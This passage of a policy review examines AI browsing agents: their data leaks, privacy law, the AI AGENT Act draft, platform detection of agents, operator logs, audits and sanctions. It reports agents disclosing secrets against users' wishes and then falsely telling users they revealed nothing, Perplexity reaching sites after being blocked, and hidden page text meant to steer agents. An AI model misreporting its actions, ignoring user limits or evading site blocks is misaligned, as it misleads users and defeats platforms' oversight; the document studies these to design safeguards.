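- If *n* ≥ *τₙ* and *s* ≥ *τₛ*, it replaces the sensitive content with a placeholder.
- If *n* ≥ *τₙ* and *s* < *τₛ*, it leaves the element unchanged.

In the washing machine purchase, the filter should remove the mother's address, replace the customer's own address with a placeholder the agent can still select, and leave the price alone. Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 662 combinations of screen and task from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages, to which they had added invented private details. The filter substantially reduced leaks of irrelevant private information and preserved the buttons and text the agent needed. *MaskClaw* (2026) adds the option of asking the user before a screenshot leaves her device.

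Agents also pass incidental data on to the sites they visit. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 shopping sessions on the live Amazon and eBay websites with two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models. Each invented customer gave the agent both relevant and irrelevant facts. One, for example, needed diabetes test strips and also mentioned being divorced. An automated judge counted every action that revealed an irrelevant fact to the shop.

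Most of the leaks came from agents' actions on the page, not from text they typed. With GPT-4o and one of the frameworks, agents on Amazon openly revealed irrelevant facts 905 times through clicks and similar actions, compared with 182 times through typed text. In a trial with 13 customers, an instruction to avoid irrelevant information raised the rate of leaks from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent started worked better and also raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. All three models are now more than a year old, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

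The problem persisted in September 2026, when *AgentTell* (2026) tested whether agents carry secrets from one website to another. Each agent learned a private fact on the first site. On the second, it could finish its task by a route that revealed the fact or by a general one that did not. Agents that had read the user's affiliation took the route that revealed it in 90.3% of sessions, although the user had asked them to withhold it. Browsers prevent scripts on one site from reading another site's protected data, but they do not stop an agent from reading the data on one site and acting on it at the next.

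### Four rules and their hard cases

These results support limits on what agents send and suggest that operators should build those limits into software instead of relying on instructions to the model. Four rules are plausible, though each needs some adjustment. An agent should take only the data its task needs, delete it afterwards, use it for nothing else, and not copy bystanders' data.

An agent often has to read a page to tell whether it is relevant, so necessity is a better test for opening and sending pages than for seeing what is on them. Unlike the ban on survey work in innocent passage, this test lets an agent compare thirty washing machines, but not copy the rest of the catalogue. The customer's past orders are a harder case because they might show which brand broke down last time, which is useful but not strictly necessary. Since the orders are hers, she can decide whether the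 agent may look.

The agent rarely needs its screenshots once the purchase is complete. The receipt and the log of actions remain useful until the period for returns and claims ends, and the customer may want her agent to remember that the space in her kitchen is 60 centimetres wide. Operators should therefore delete screenshots by default and keep the few records she would want.

The ban on a second purpose is hardest to apply to repairs. If the agent fails at the checkout, the operator wants to see the page to fix the fault, which would also help later customers. An error report that the agent could not find the payment button may be enough, and the operator can rebuild the page with invented data for testing. The operator has a weaker excuse for adding the shop's prices to its own database, because it could send a crawler under its own name and accept the shop's decision to allow or refuse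 it.

A ban on copying bystanders' data makes more sense if it applies only to copies kept after the task ends. A ban on all copying would prevent an agent from summarising reviews, because sending the text to a server copies it. The agent can report that eleven reviewers complained about noise without keeping their names. If a reviewer recommends an installer, the customer may want to save the installer's phone number, as she could have done by hand. That copy should go to her and not into the operator's records.

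With these adjustments, the rules differ by act and by whose data is involved:

| Act | The user's data | Bystanders' data | The platform's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Pages she lets the agent open | Pages the task requires | Pages the task requires |
| Sending | What the next step needs | What the next step needs, without names where possible | What the next step needs |
| Keeping | As long as she wants | Until the task ends, unless she saves something for herself | Until the task ends, apart from her receipt |
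| Reusing | Only if she separately agrees | Only on a legal ground that does not depend on her consent | Only with the platform's permission or under the rules for crawlers |

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable living person, including what that person has published. It therefore protects reviewers as well as the customer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal obligations depend on its field, its actions and whose rights it affects more than on its internal design. It advises the agent's provider to start by listing the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For a shopping agent, the list should include reviewers and anyone in the customer's address book.

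The GDPR's definition of processing includes consulting, storing and using data, so the same principles in Article 5 apply to all four acts. Data minimisation restricts a company to personal data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Purpose limitation requires the company to specify that purpose when it collects the data and forbids later uses incompatible with that purpose. Storage limitation requires it to stop keeping the data in identifiable form once it no longer needs them for that purpose.

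These principles resemble the first three candidate rules, but a ban on "incompatible" purposes leaves more room for argument than a ban on any second purpose. Article 6 requires companies to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the data was collected, the kind of data and the consequences for the person. An operator would have a weak case for training a model on a stranger's message that its agent came across while looking for something else.

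Suppose the customer asks her agent to search her messages for the evening when her brother can help carry the machine. The GDPR does not bind her, because Article 2 exempts a "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets this exemption narrowly. The court denied it to a woman who published details about her fellow parish volunteers online (*Lindqvist*, 2003) and to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014).

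The exemption does not cover the operator either. Under the GDPR's recitals, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. A friend's message that the customer reads on her phone can therefore be outside the GDPR until her agent sends it to the operator's server.

The operator then needs a legal ground for handling the friend's message. The friend has not consented and has no contract with the operator, so the operator would probably rely on legitimate interests, which the friend's interests can override. That ground is plausible for finding the brother's message but much weaker for uploading the whole inbox, since the agent could have searched for the brother's name instead.

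If a friend's message mentions an illness, legitimate interests alone are not enough to justify processing it, because Article 9 sets stricter conditions for health data. The agent has to read a message to detect such data, so the safest design is to do the first reading on the user's own device and send only what the task needs.

### The data clause in the AI AGENT Act

Section 3(g)(1)(C) of Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a US discussion draft, would forbid an agent to collect, use or share user data "except as reasonably necessary" for the services the user has delegated. The agent also could not use, share or retain the data for "advertising, behavioral profiling, sale, or any other secondary commercial purpose". Users could not waive this protection by contract or consent. The draft is stricter here than the table above, which would let a user agree to the reuse of her own data.

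The clause does not mention AI training. Training a commercial model on customers' screenshots looks like a secondary commercial purpose, but an operator could argue that improving the agent is part of providing the service. A final version of the law should settle this.

Section 3(g)(1)(C) protects data that the user gives the agent or that the agent accesses on her behalf. It gives less protection to other people whose information the agent encounters. Warner defines user data as information linkable to "a specific person", who need not be the user, so a friend's message in her inbox might count. But necessity under the clause depends on what the user delegated, and the draft's complaint procedure is for users, platforms and agents, so a friend who learned that an operator had kept the message would have no clear way to complain. The clause also does not cover platform data that concerns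 no individual, such as prices and rankings.

### The order to delete Amazon customers' data

In a March 2026 injunction, a court ordered Perplexity to delete the Amazon customer data its agent had collected through the disputed access, although the order never took effect. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026), the order covered every copy, including those held by Perplexity's employees and by outside companies such as web hosts, and required Perplexity to certify its compliance in a declaration.

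According to eWeek, Judge Chesney found strong evidence that Comet sent private account information to Perplexity's servers to carry out the tasks customers had requested. Her order followed from her view that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, so it did not depend on Perplexity having taken more data than it needed or reused it.

The duty to delete ended in August, when the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The appeals court based its decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not rule on how long an operator may keep pictures of a customer's account.

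The order would have been hard to enforce in any case, because Amazon would have had to rely largely on Perplexity's own declaration. Deleting stored copies also does not change a model that a company has already trained on them.

### Agents as cover for collecting training data

Pattison and colleagues take seriously some critics' fear that a right of access for agents would mainly help companies that collect training data. They cite an estimate that, at the peak in 2025, training crawlers produced as much as 32 times the traffic of user-directed agents. If sites had to admit any software labeled as acting for a user, companies could label their training crawlers that way to get access.

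Pattison and colleagues reply that sites could block any agent that did not identify itself and show a user's authorization. The right of access they propose also does not let an agent gather training data while doing a user's task.

This addresses the worry about crawlers that pose as agents, but it is less convincing about real agents whose operators keep the pages. If ten thousand customers each send an agent that reads thirty pages, the operator receives 300,000 page views, enough to cover much of a large shop's catalogue even though every visit was genuine. The shop could not tell from signed requests whether the operator kept the pages.

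The risk that an operator will use customers' visits to collect data for itself is greatest behind logins and paywalls. Crawlers can already read many public pages, so the operator gains little by collecting those through its customers' agents. A newspaper's archive or the posts in a private group are more valuable to it because a subscriber's or member's agent can reach them and a crawler normally cannot.

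A total ban on agents would still be too broad, because it would also exclude operators that delete what they receive. Pattison and colleagues accept bystanders' privacy as a reason for restricting agents, and a platform could protect that privacy with a narrower rule. It could admit agents to its product pages but bar them from members' photos until their operators agree to an independent audit.

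### What a platform can verify afterwards

Once a page has reached an operator's server, the platform cannot observe what happens to it. Agents' assurances are unreliable. *AgentTell* found that in 34.5% of the sessions in which agents leaked a secret, they falsely told the user they had disclosed no personal or account information. Filters on the user's device also cannot control what a company does with data the task legitimately required, a limit Shen and colleagues acknowledge in their own.

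If an agent runs on the user's device, outsiders can check some of what it sends by recording the traffic that leaves the device, as Vekaria and colleagues did. They can't do this for a cloud browser, because the page goes straight to the operator's machine.

An assistant's later answers sometimes show signs that it has reused information about a user. Vekaria and colleagues gave the browser assistants clues about an invented user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then tested whether later answers reflected them. In the search experiments, four assistants showed signs of profiling on all five attributes, while two showed no strong signs.

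A shop could adapt this method by adding a harmless invented detail to the pages it sends to one operator's agents, such as an accessory that nobody can order. If the accessory later appeared in answers from the operator's model to people who had never visited the shop, the shop would have good evidence that the operator had reused its pages. If the accessory never appeared, the shop would learn little, because the operator might have kept the pages without using them, or used them in ways the shop could not detect.

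An auditor with access to the operator's storage and training records could find out more. Small shops cannot afford such audits, so one audit would have to serve many platforms. It would also need to cover any companies that store data for the operator.

The most dependable protection is for platforms to send agents less data. A programming interface can return a machine's width, noise level and price without the reviewers' names. On pages for declared agents, a shop can show only the delivery address the customer has chosen instead of her whole address book. This gives platforms a practical reason to welcome agents that identify themselves, because a shop that never sent a reviewer's name does not have to wonder whether the operator deleted it.

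## How platforms detect agents and violations

A shop can send agents a leaner page only if it recognises them, and it can enforce its rules only if it notices when an agent breaks one. It therefore has to determine separately whether a visitor is automated, which agent it is, and whether it has broken a rule. A shop may be certain that software is clicking its buttons without knowing whose software it is, or know which company's agent placed an order without being able to tell whether the customer wanted it.

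Platforms have six main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The visit came from a data centre or from an operator's published addresses | Whether a person or her agent is using a home connection |
| Browser traits, such as screen size and fonts | The browser runs in an unusual or standardised environment, as many cloud browsers do | Who is controlling an ordinary browser |
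| Timing and movement | The visitor types, scrolls or clicks unlike most people | The reason, which may be assistive software |
| Challenges, such as CAPTCHAs | The visitor can solve the puzzle | That the visitor is human |
| Decoy pages | A program followed a link that people do not see, or an AI service knows a page it should not | Anything about an agent that never touches the decoy |
| Account records | A login from a new place, or a sudden change in buying habits | Whether the customer sent an agent or a thief has her password |

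Some operators disguise their agents, so the absence of suspicious traces does not prove that a visitor is human.

### Telling software from people

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up nine test sites with different defences and sent six AI agents, older bots and human visitors to them. OpenClaw got past every defence, including the CAPTCHAs, and so did Claude for Chrome with one of the two models tested. But the agents left recognisable traces. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the tool, if any, behind each visit. It was right 59.6% of the time from network addresses alone, 93.1% from browser traits and 99.3% from all the technical evidence together. The human visits came from the researchers' own two computers, so the classifier would probably make more mistakes with real customers' machines.

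*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) concentrates on how visitors move and type. Seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. The students moved the pointer continuously and typed at an uneven pace, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each target. The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members a detector finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, with 1 as a perfect score. Detection based on behaviour alone scored 0.999, compared with 0.82 for browser traits. On a task missing from the training data, behaviour alone scored 0.63 to 0.80, and adding browser traits raised this to at least 0.93.

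Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots on the same seven agents. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven, but they had trained it on those same agents.

Many detectors classify visitors only as people or bots, with no category for AI agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors of this kind and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four classed between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added a category for agents, their detectors recognised every agent session. This result may not generalise, because all the agent sessions came from one model using one browser-control tool, and the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs.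 The detectors picked up traces of the tool, which an agent that controls its browser differently might not leave. The extra category is still useful to a shop that wants to treat customers' agents differently from scrapers.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) points out that a site can run detection software without blocking anyone, so the number of sites that run it does not measure how many agents they turn away.

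### Telling one agent from another

A signature shows which operator's key signed a request, so the shop has to guess only about agents that do not sign. It can ask those agents what they are. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents on an online survey. Google's Gemini refused to complete it in all 90 trials because the consent form required human answers. Claude correctly named itself 33 times, called itself ChatGPT once and denied using AI once. Perplexity's agent was detectable because the survey page registered its answers as pasted text. Asking is easy, but it does not detect agents that answer falsely.

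Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, compared six agents with 30 people and three crawlers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT made almost identical network connections but differed in request timing and in mouse and keyboard use. A classifier made no mistakes when given complete visits. After three requests, its F1 score was only a little over 0.6, so a shop that had to decide early would often be wrong.

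Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the AI model inside an agent. They recorded 14 models doing tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and their classifier identified individual models with F1 scores of up to 0.96. When they changed the software that connects the models to the browser, accuracy fell almost to chance. Training the classifier on both versions brought the average back to between 0.74 and 0.81. For most models, the classifier was only moderately better than chance at detecting that a visitor was not one of the models it had been trained on.

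A shop has little use for the model's name, because it needs to hold an operator responsible and two operators can use the same model. The name is more useful to a hostile site, which Lugoloobi and colleagues warn could choose an attack known to work on that model.

If shops begin to welcome agents, people who run older bots will have a reason to disguise them as agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that ordinary scripts can use agents' tools to pass as agents. It adds that reliable detection usually requires large and varied samples of traffic, which favours companies that already see much of the web's traffic. A small shop will therefore probably buy detection from the same few companies that might supply its list of trusted operators.

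### Agents in the user's own browser

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) describes agents in consumer browsers such as Comet as indistinguishable from people in a site's logs. That is fair for ordinary server logs, which record little beyond an address and a user-agent string. A script on the page can collect more, and in Fayolle and colleagues' tests even agents on the user's own machine had recognisable browser traits. Network evidence alone identified every cloud agent in those tests but could not separate the agents that ran locally.

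These agents are the hardest to detect because they use the customer's own connection, device and account, so the IP address, browser and account records all look normal. They might differ from the customer only in subtle browser traits and behaviour, and behaviour takes time to observe. In Wang and colleagues' tests, detection from behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes, but most agents had finished their tasks by then. If the agent takes over only at the checkout, the shop has even less behaviour to observe.

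Observing behaviour also affects privacy, because the script records how every visitor types and moves the mouse. A shop that looks for agents this way collects data that could identify its human customers. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and colleagues in which more than 150,000 people lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within a minute of starting to browse.

### How often a flagged visitor is human

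Even an accurate detector can flag many people, because most visitors are people. In a hypothetical example, a shop receives 1,000,000 visits, of which undeclared agents make 2% and people make the rest. Its detector catches 90% of the agent visits but also wrongly flags 1% of the human visits, or 9,800 in total.

- Agents make 20,000 visits, and the detector flags 18,000 of them.
- People make 980,000 visits, and the detector flags 9,800 of them.

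The detector therefore flags 27,800 visits, of which 9,800, or about 35%, are human. In general,

*human share of flagged visits = f(1 − a) / [f(1 − a) + ca]*

where *a* is the share of visits that agents make, *c* is the share of agents the detector catches, and *f* is the share of people it wrongly flags.

Catching more agents barely improves the result. If the detector caught all of them, 33% of the flagged visits would still be human. The error rate for people matters much more:

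| People wrongly flagged | Human visits flagged | All visits flagged | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 18,980 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 4,900 | 22,900 | 21% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 27,800 | 35% |
| 2.58% | 25,284 | 43,284 | 58% |
| 5% | 49,000 | 67,000 | 73% |

The 2.58% rate comes from *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), and the other rates are invented. The paper's human sample did not cover mobile browsers or assistive tools.

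The human share of flagged visits also depends on how common agents are. With the original 1% error rate, it would be 85% if agents made only 0.2% of visits, but 9% if they made 10%. A detector that works well for a large shop could therefore work badly for a village club's website that agents rarely visit.

Laboratory studies are too small to show which row of the table applies to a real shop. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes on the human sessions held back for testing, but there were only about 109 of them. By a common rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* independent trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is nearly 3%.

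Detectors are also much more likely to mistake some people for software than others. A customer who uses a screen reader or only a keyboard may never move a pointer, and one who dictates may fill a text box all at once. Detectors can associate both patterns with software. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), an earlier study of disguised bots, reports that privacy tools can cause false alarms too.

Suppose that users of assistive software make 1% of the human visits in the invented example, and that the detector flags 30% of those visits. These false flags would account for 2,940 of the 9,800 mistakes, although the overall error rate would still be 1%. The detector would probably flag the same people every time they came back, because they would still be using the same software. A shop should therefore ask a vendor for the detector's overall error rate and for how often it wrongly flags these customers.

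*FP-Inconsistent* suggests giving suspicious visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and storing the result so they do not have to solve one on every visit. This helps many people, but a visual puzzle works poorly for a blind customer, especially when some agents can solve it. A shop can instead message a logged-in customer to ask whether she approves the order, which matters more to the shop than whether she clicked the button herself.

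### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

A company needs better evidence than a detector's score to publicly accuse an operator of evasion. Cloudflare tried to provide such evidence in August 2025, after customers complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages even though they had blocked both of its declared bots.

Cloudflare bought new domains, which no search engine had indexed, and did not make them discoverable. It used the sites' robots.txt files to ban all bots and set firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared bots. When its testers asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their content in detail.

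According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), after a firewall blocked Perplexity's declared bot, a visitor that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser requested the pages from addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million declared requests. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt banned it, and again when Cloudflare replaced the ban with a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

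Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* reports that Perplexity put its own use of BrowserBase at fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Perplexity also called Cloudflare's systems "fundamentally inadequate" for telling legitimate assistants from threats, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity argued that a site that shows a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person.

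The new domains are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages after the sites had refused it, because its answers described pages that hardly anyone else could have known about. The argument about BrowserBase does not rebut this, since a handful of requests through a rented browser would have been enough to get the pages. Perplexity's complaint about telling assistants from threats is also irrelevant, because the sites had refused both helpful and harmful bots.

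Cloudflare's daily totals are less convincing. Cloudflare says only that it recognised the traffic by "a combination of machine learning and network signals", so outsiders cannot check whether most of those requests were made for BrowserBase's other customers. Cloudflare also sells protection against such traffic.

The test also did not show that Perplexity was crawling in bulk. Cloudflare's testers asked Perplexity about the sites, so it may have fetched the pages at a user's request, and operators disagree about whether robots.txt covers such fetches. The case is clearer for the firewall, which blocked by name the fetcher Perplexity uses for user requests. An agent should stop at such a block no matter who asked for the page.

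### Violations that the platform cannot see

Cloudflare could catch Perplexity because the answers revealed what had happened. Many other violations leave the platform with much less evidence.

| Possible violation | What the shop can observe | What it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sending too many requests | The load on its server | Which undeclared copies belong to one operator |
| Opening a forbidden page | The request | Whether the agent had read the rule |
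| Returning under another name after a refusal | Similar traces, or knowledge of a decoy page | Often, firm proof of who sent the second visitor |
| Keeping or reusing data | Almost nothing | The operator's storage and training records |
| Exceeding the user's instructions | An ordinary order | The instructions |

If the agent orders a 62-centimetre-wide machine for a 60-centimetre space, the shop receives a normal order. If the operator adds the agent's screenshots to its training data, it does so on its own servers, where the shop can't see it. Sometimes only the operator can discover what went wrong, and it may do so late, as Anthropic did with some of Claude's actions on outside websites.

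The shop's records may not show that an agent was involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that services often log an agent's actions as if the user had performed them. A delegation credential that names both the user and the agent would correct this. But the shop still would not have the customer's instructions or know what happened to the screenshots, so those records must come from the operator.

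### What the operator's log should contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions during and after its work. It also asks developers to let users inspect what an agent did for them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps. The log therefore has to preserve the order in which the agent read information, passed checks, consulted others and acted, rather than just list isolated actions.

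*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists fields such a log should have. The table applies them to the order for the 62-centimetre machine and adds a final row on data handling.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | One quiet front-loader, at most 60 cm wide, under 600 euros | Whether the order matched the request |
| Authority | The delegation token, its limits and its status at 09:14 | Whether the customer had already revoked it |
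| Input | The product page gave the width as 62 cm | Whether the shop or the agent made the mistake |
| Action and result | The agent ordered one machine for 579 euros, and the shop confirmed | What happened |
| Checks | The price passed; no software checked the width; nobody asked the customer | Which safeguard was missing |
| Delegation | Another company's agent booked the delivery | Who acted next, and with what authority |
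| Links | The order relied on the page read at 09:12 | How one step led to another |
| Data handling | The server received a screenshot at 09:12 and deleted it at 09:20 | Whether the operator says it kept the page |

The software around the model should write these entries, because agents sometimes give false accounts of what they did. The Singapore Consensus also recommends that developers record an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The recorded reasoning can help explain a mistake, but it is weaker evidence than a record of the action.

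An operator accused of wrongdoing has a motive to edit its log. A hash chain makes this harder by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on the previous one:

*fingerprintₙ = H(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)*

*H* is a hash function, as in the pairwise identifiers. If the operator changes an old entry, every later fingerprint changes too. The operator could still hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with a third party, such as whoever runs a public transparency log. The third party can then show that the operator's log was rewritten without having seen the customer's data.

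A hash chain cannot reveal something the operator never recorded. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore examines what happens when logs are missing, as well as what they contain. The shop's own log can expose some gaps. If the shop received 31 signed requests and the operator's log shows only 30, the operator has a discrepancy to explain. No such second record exists when an employee copies a screenshot into a training set. *Auditable Agents* found that checking each action beforehand and recording it took less than ten milliseconds, so the added time is a poor excuse for keeping no log.

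A complete log could become a store of private information that the operator should have deleted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests removing sensitive fields from recorded inputs, encrypting selected fields, and limiting who may use the log and how long the operator keeps it. In a dispute, the shop needs only the entries about its own transaction, not the customer's spending limit or her visits to other shops.

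### What an audit should test

A log can help to resolve a complaint about one visit, but an operator's general promises need separate checks. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that verify claims about an agent, such as what data it collects, and that the issuer can revoke. To support such a certificate, an auditor would have to do at least four things:

- choose visits from platforms' records, so that the operator cannot pick the sample, and check that each appears in the operator's log;
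- follow some screenshots from arrival to deletion, including backups and copies held by other companies;
- search the training data for material from customers' visits;
- run test purchases with known instructions and compare the results with the log.

The auditor would need to repeat these checks whenever the operator replaced the agent's model or its storage system.

Siddharth Yadav and Ambika Sondhi, writing for ORF Middle East, suggest requiring AI companies to file compliance reports. Governments would compare these with a database of sites that had opted out of AI crawling and with anonymous data from security companies. The comparison could expose an operator that claimed to respect opt-outs while its bots kept returning, but it would not reveal what the operator did with pages it had already collected. It would also depend on security companies attributing traffic correctly, which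 Perplexity disputed in its own case. Governments would therefore need to see the evidence behind each attribution as well as the totals.

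## Sanctions, and what platforms owe the agents they restrict

A shop that catches an agent breaking its rules has to match its response to the harm and the strength of its evidence. It also has to consider who the response will affect, because the user who loses access may have had no part in the violation.

### From a warning to a lawsuit

The table lists the main sanctions, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

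| Sanction | What happens | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The platform tells the operator or the user which rule the agent broke | Nobody loses access |
| Rate limit | The platform answers fewer of the agent's requests | Users wait longer, and the operator has to ration requests among its agents |
| Fee | The platform charges for use above a free allowance | The operator, which may pass the cost on to users |
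| Block | The platform refuses the agent | Every user of a blocked operator, including those whose agents behaved well |
| Revoked credential | The issuer cancels an operator's certificate or one user's delegation token | All the operator's users, wherever platforms rely on the certificate; only one user if it is a token |
| Loss of registration | A regulator removes the operator from its register | The operator and all its users, on every platform that requires registration |
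| Lawsuit | A court awards damages or orders someone to stop | Usually the operator, occasionally the user |

A platform can also close the user's account, as Nikita Bier threatened to do at X, but this punishes the user even if the operator's design was at fault. It makes sense when the user told the agent to break the rules, or when they kept using it after a clear warning.

The shop often cannot tell whose fault a violation was. If an agent requests the same page every second, the customer may have asked for constant price checks, or the operator's software may be stuck in a loop. A rate limit solves the shop's problem in both cases and gives the operator time to find the cause in its log. Blocking the agent would punish the customer for what may be the operator's programming error.

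The shop need not always start with the mildest sanction in the table. An agent that tests stolen card numbers should lose access immediately. An agent that returns under another name after a refusal should too, because its operator has already ignored a milder response.

A platform should disclose any sanction it imposes on an agent. Pattison and colleagues complain that platforms block agents or degrade their access, often in secret. A shop could, for example, show an agent only half its washing machines. The agent would then report that no quiet machine costs less than 600 euros, and the customer would have no reason to doubt it. If the shop refused the agent openly, she could at least look for herself. The notice should include the rule, the length of the sanction and instructions for contesting it. The shop can withhold the technical clue that exposed the agent, because a fraudster would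 use it to hide better next time.

### A test for restrictions

Pattison and colleagues hold that restrictions should address concrete harms "by the least restrictive means available". Adding a comparison of costs and benefits gives a test of proportionate restriction with three parts:

1. The restriction serves a legitimate aim and actually helps to achieve it.
2. No milder restriction would achieve the aim about as well.
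3. The restriction gains more than it costs, counting the costs to users and bystanders as well as to the platform.

The third part matters because even the mildest effective measure can be excessive. If the only way to stop one rare kind of fraud were to demand a passport scan for every order, a shop should probably tolerate the fraud.

The platform should have to give the reason for a restriction, because only it knows how busy its servers are and how much fraud it suffers. A village club or a personal blog needs much less justification, since its refusal does other people very little harm.

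### Server load, fraud and privacy

Server load is a legitimate concern but rarely a good reason for a ban. If a shop allowed the operator of ten thousand price-checking agents 20 requests a second in total, each agent could still check about every eight minutes, which is frequent enough for someone waiting for a washing machine to get cheaper. The shop could reduce the load further by letting the operator share results among its agents.

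Fraud justifies stricter limits, but mostly on orders. A shop can require a delegation token, ask the customer to confirm an expensive purchase, or delay the first orders from an unfamiliar operator. If an agent reveals neither its operator nor its user, the shop cannot apply these measures and may fairly refuse the order. It still has little reason to stop the agent from reading public product pages.

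Amazon blocked Meta's Muse and complained about identification. In November, after Meta had begun signing some of Muse's requests, Marketplace still listed Amazon among the retailers that blocked shopping agents. This does not prove that Amazon's complaint was a pretext, because Meta signed only some of the requests. A proportionate response would have been to tell Meta which requests Muse had to sign and to let Muse in once it signed them.

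Protecting bystanders' privacy is a good reason to ban agents completely only when most of what an agent would see is other people's data. A shop can hide its reviewers' names from agents, but a patients' support group would have nothing left for an agent to read if it removed its members' posts, so it may ban agents altogether.

### Lost advertising

Advertising is a harder case because an agent may cause a real loss even when it behaves perfectly. Suppose a free news site earns 20 euros for every thousand pages people view. Each time an agent reads a page in a person's place, the site loses 2 cents and still has to pay for the server. It can legitimately try to recover that money, since advertising funds its articles, but a fee of 2 cents per page would replace the income and harm the user less than a ban. A user whose agent read thirty pages would pay 60 cents, which many people would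 accept for help with an expensive purchase. A small site with no practical way to collect such fees has a better excuse for blocking agents.

An online shop has a weaker case for excluding an agent because it earns money when the agent buys something. Sellers pay the shop for prominent places in its search results, hoping to change what customers choose. A customer may use an agent to avoid that influence, and the shop should not be able to exclude the agent for doing so. Advertising income may keep the shop's prices down, but if agents reduce that income, the shop can raise its prices or charge sellers differently.

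The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to try to influence agents instead of people, and thinks it will be hard to separate legitimate persuasion from interference. A true claim such as "quietest machine in independent tests" is ordinary advertising, but hidden text that instructs agents to ignore other brands is an attack. A shop that sells space for such text would have no right to complain about agents that try to avoid it.

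### The platform's own agent

A platform that excludes other companies' agents to protect its own has no legitimate aim, so the restriction fails the first part of the test. Few platforms will admit to this motive, but outsiders can check whether the platform's own agent has to obey the same limits. If a shop says agents misread its delivery options, its own assistant should have to meet the same accuracy standard.

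A platform may reasonably treat outside agents somewhat differently from its own, because it can inspect its own agent's code and switch that agent off. It cannot do this with an outside agent, so it may ask for proof of identity or an audit. An outside agent that meets those conditions should get the same access as the platform's own.

### Places kept for people

Wikipedia banned the TomWikiAssist agent to protect its volunteers' time. Suppose an agent writes one article a minute and a volunteer needs 20 minutes to check each one. A single agent would keep 20 volunteers constantly busy. A limit of three articles a day would reduce the work to one hour a day, but a thousand agents under the same limit would still create a thousand hours of work a day.

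The ban passes the test because it serves a legitimate aim, a milder limit would probably fail, and readers lose little if an encyclopedia written by volunteers grows more slowly. Wikipedia also lets operators request approval for a bot before it edits. This matters because operators need some reason to let their agents identify themselves, as TomWikiAssist did.

Other sites can make the same argument if they offer human company, as a forum for bereaved parents does. It is less convincing from a social network that fills its users' feeds with posts from its own AI characters.

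### The AI AGENT Act as a worked example

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill, would turn several of these duties into law. Senator Mark Warner published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from his office, describes a framework that would let trusted agents into major platforms and require them to serve their users' best interests.

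According to the official record, Warner is the bill's only sponsor and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

The introduced bill has the same four main components as the draft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's account: delegation, access for agents, duties for agents and registration. The details below come from Warner's June text. It would work as follows:

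1. **Coverage.** The duties apply to platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.
2. **Delegation.** A user may appoint an agent to shop, manage her posts and change her account settings "on the same terms as a user".
3. **Registration.** The agent's operator registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The FTC may let operators register by declaring that they comply.
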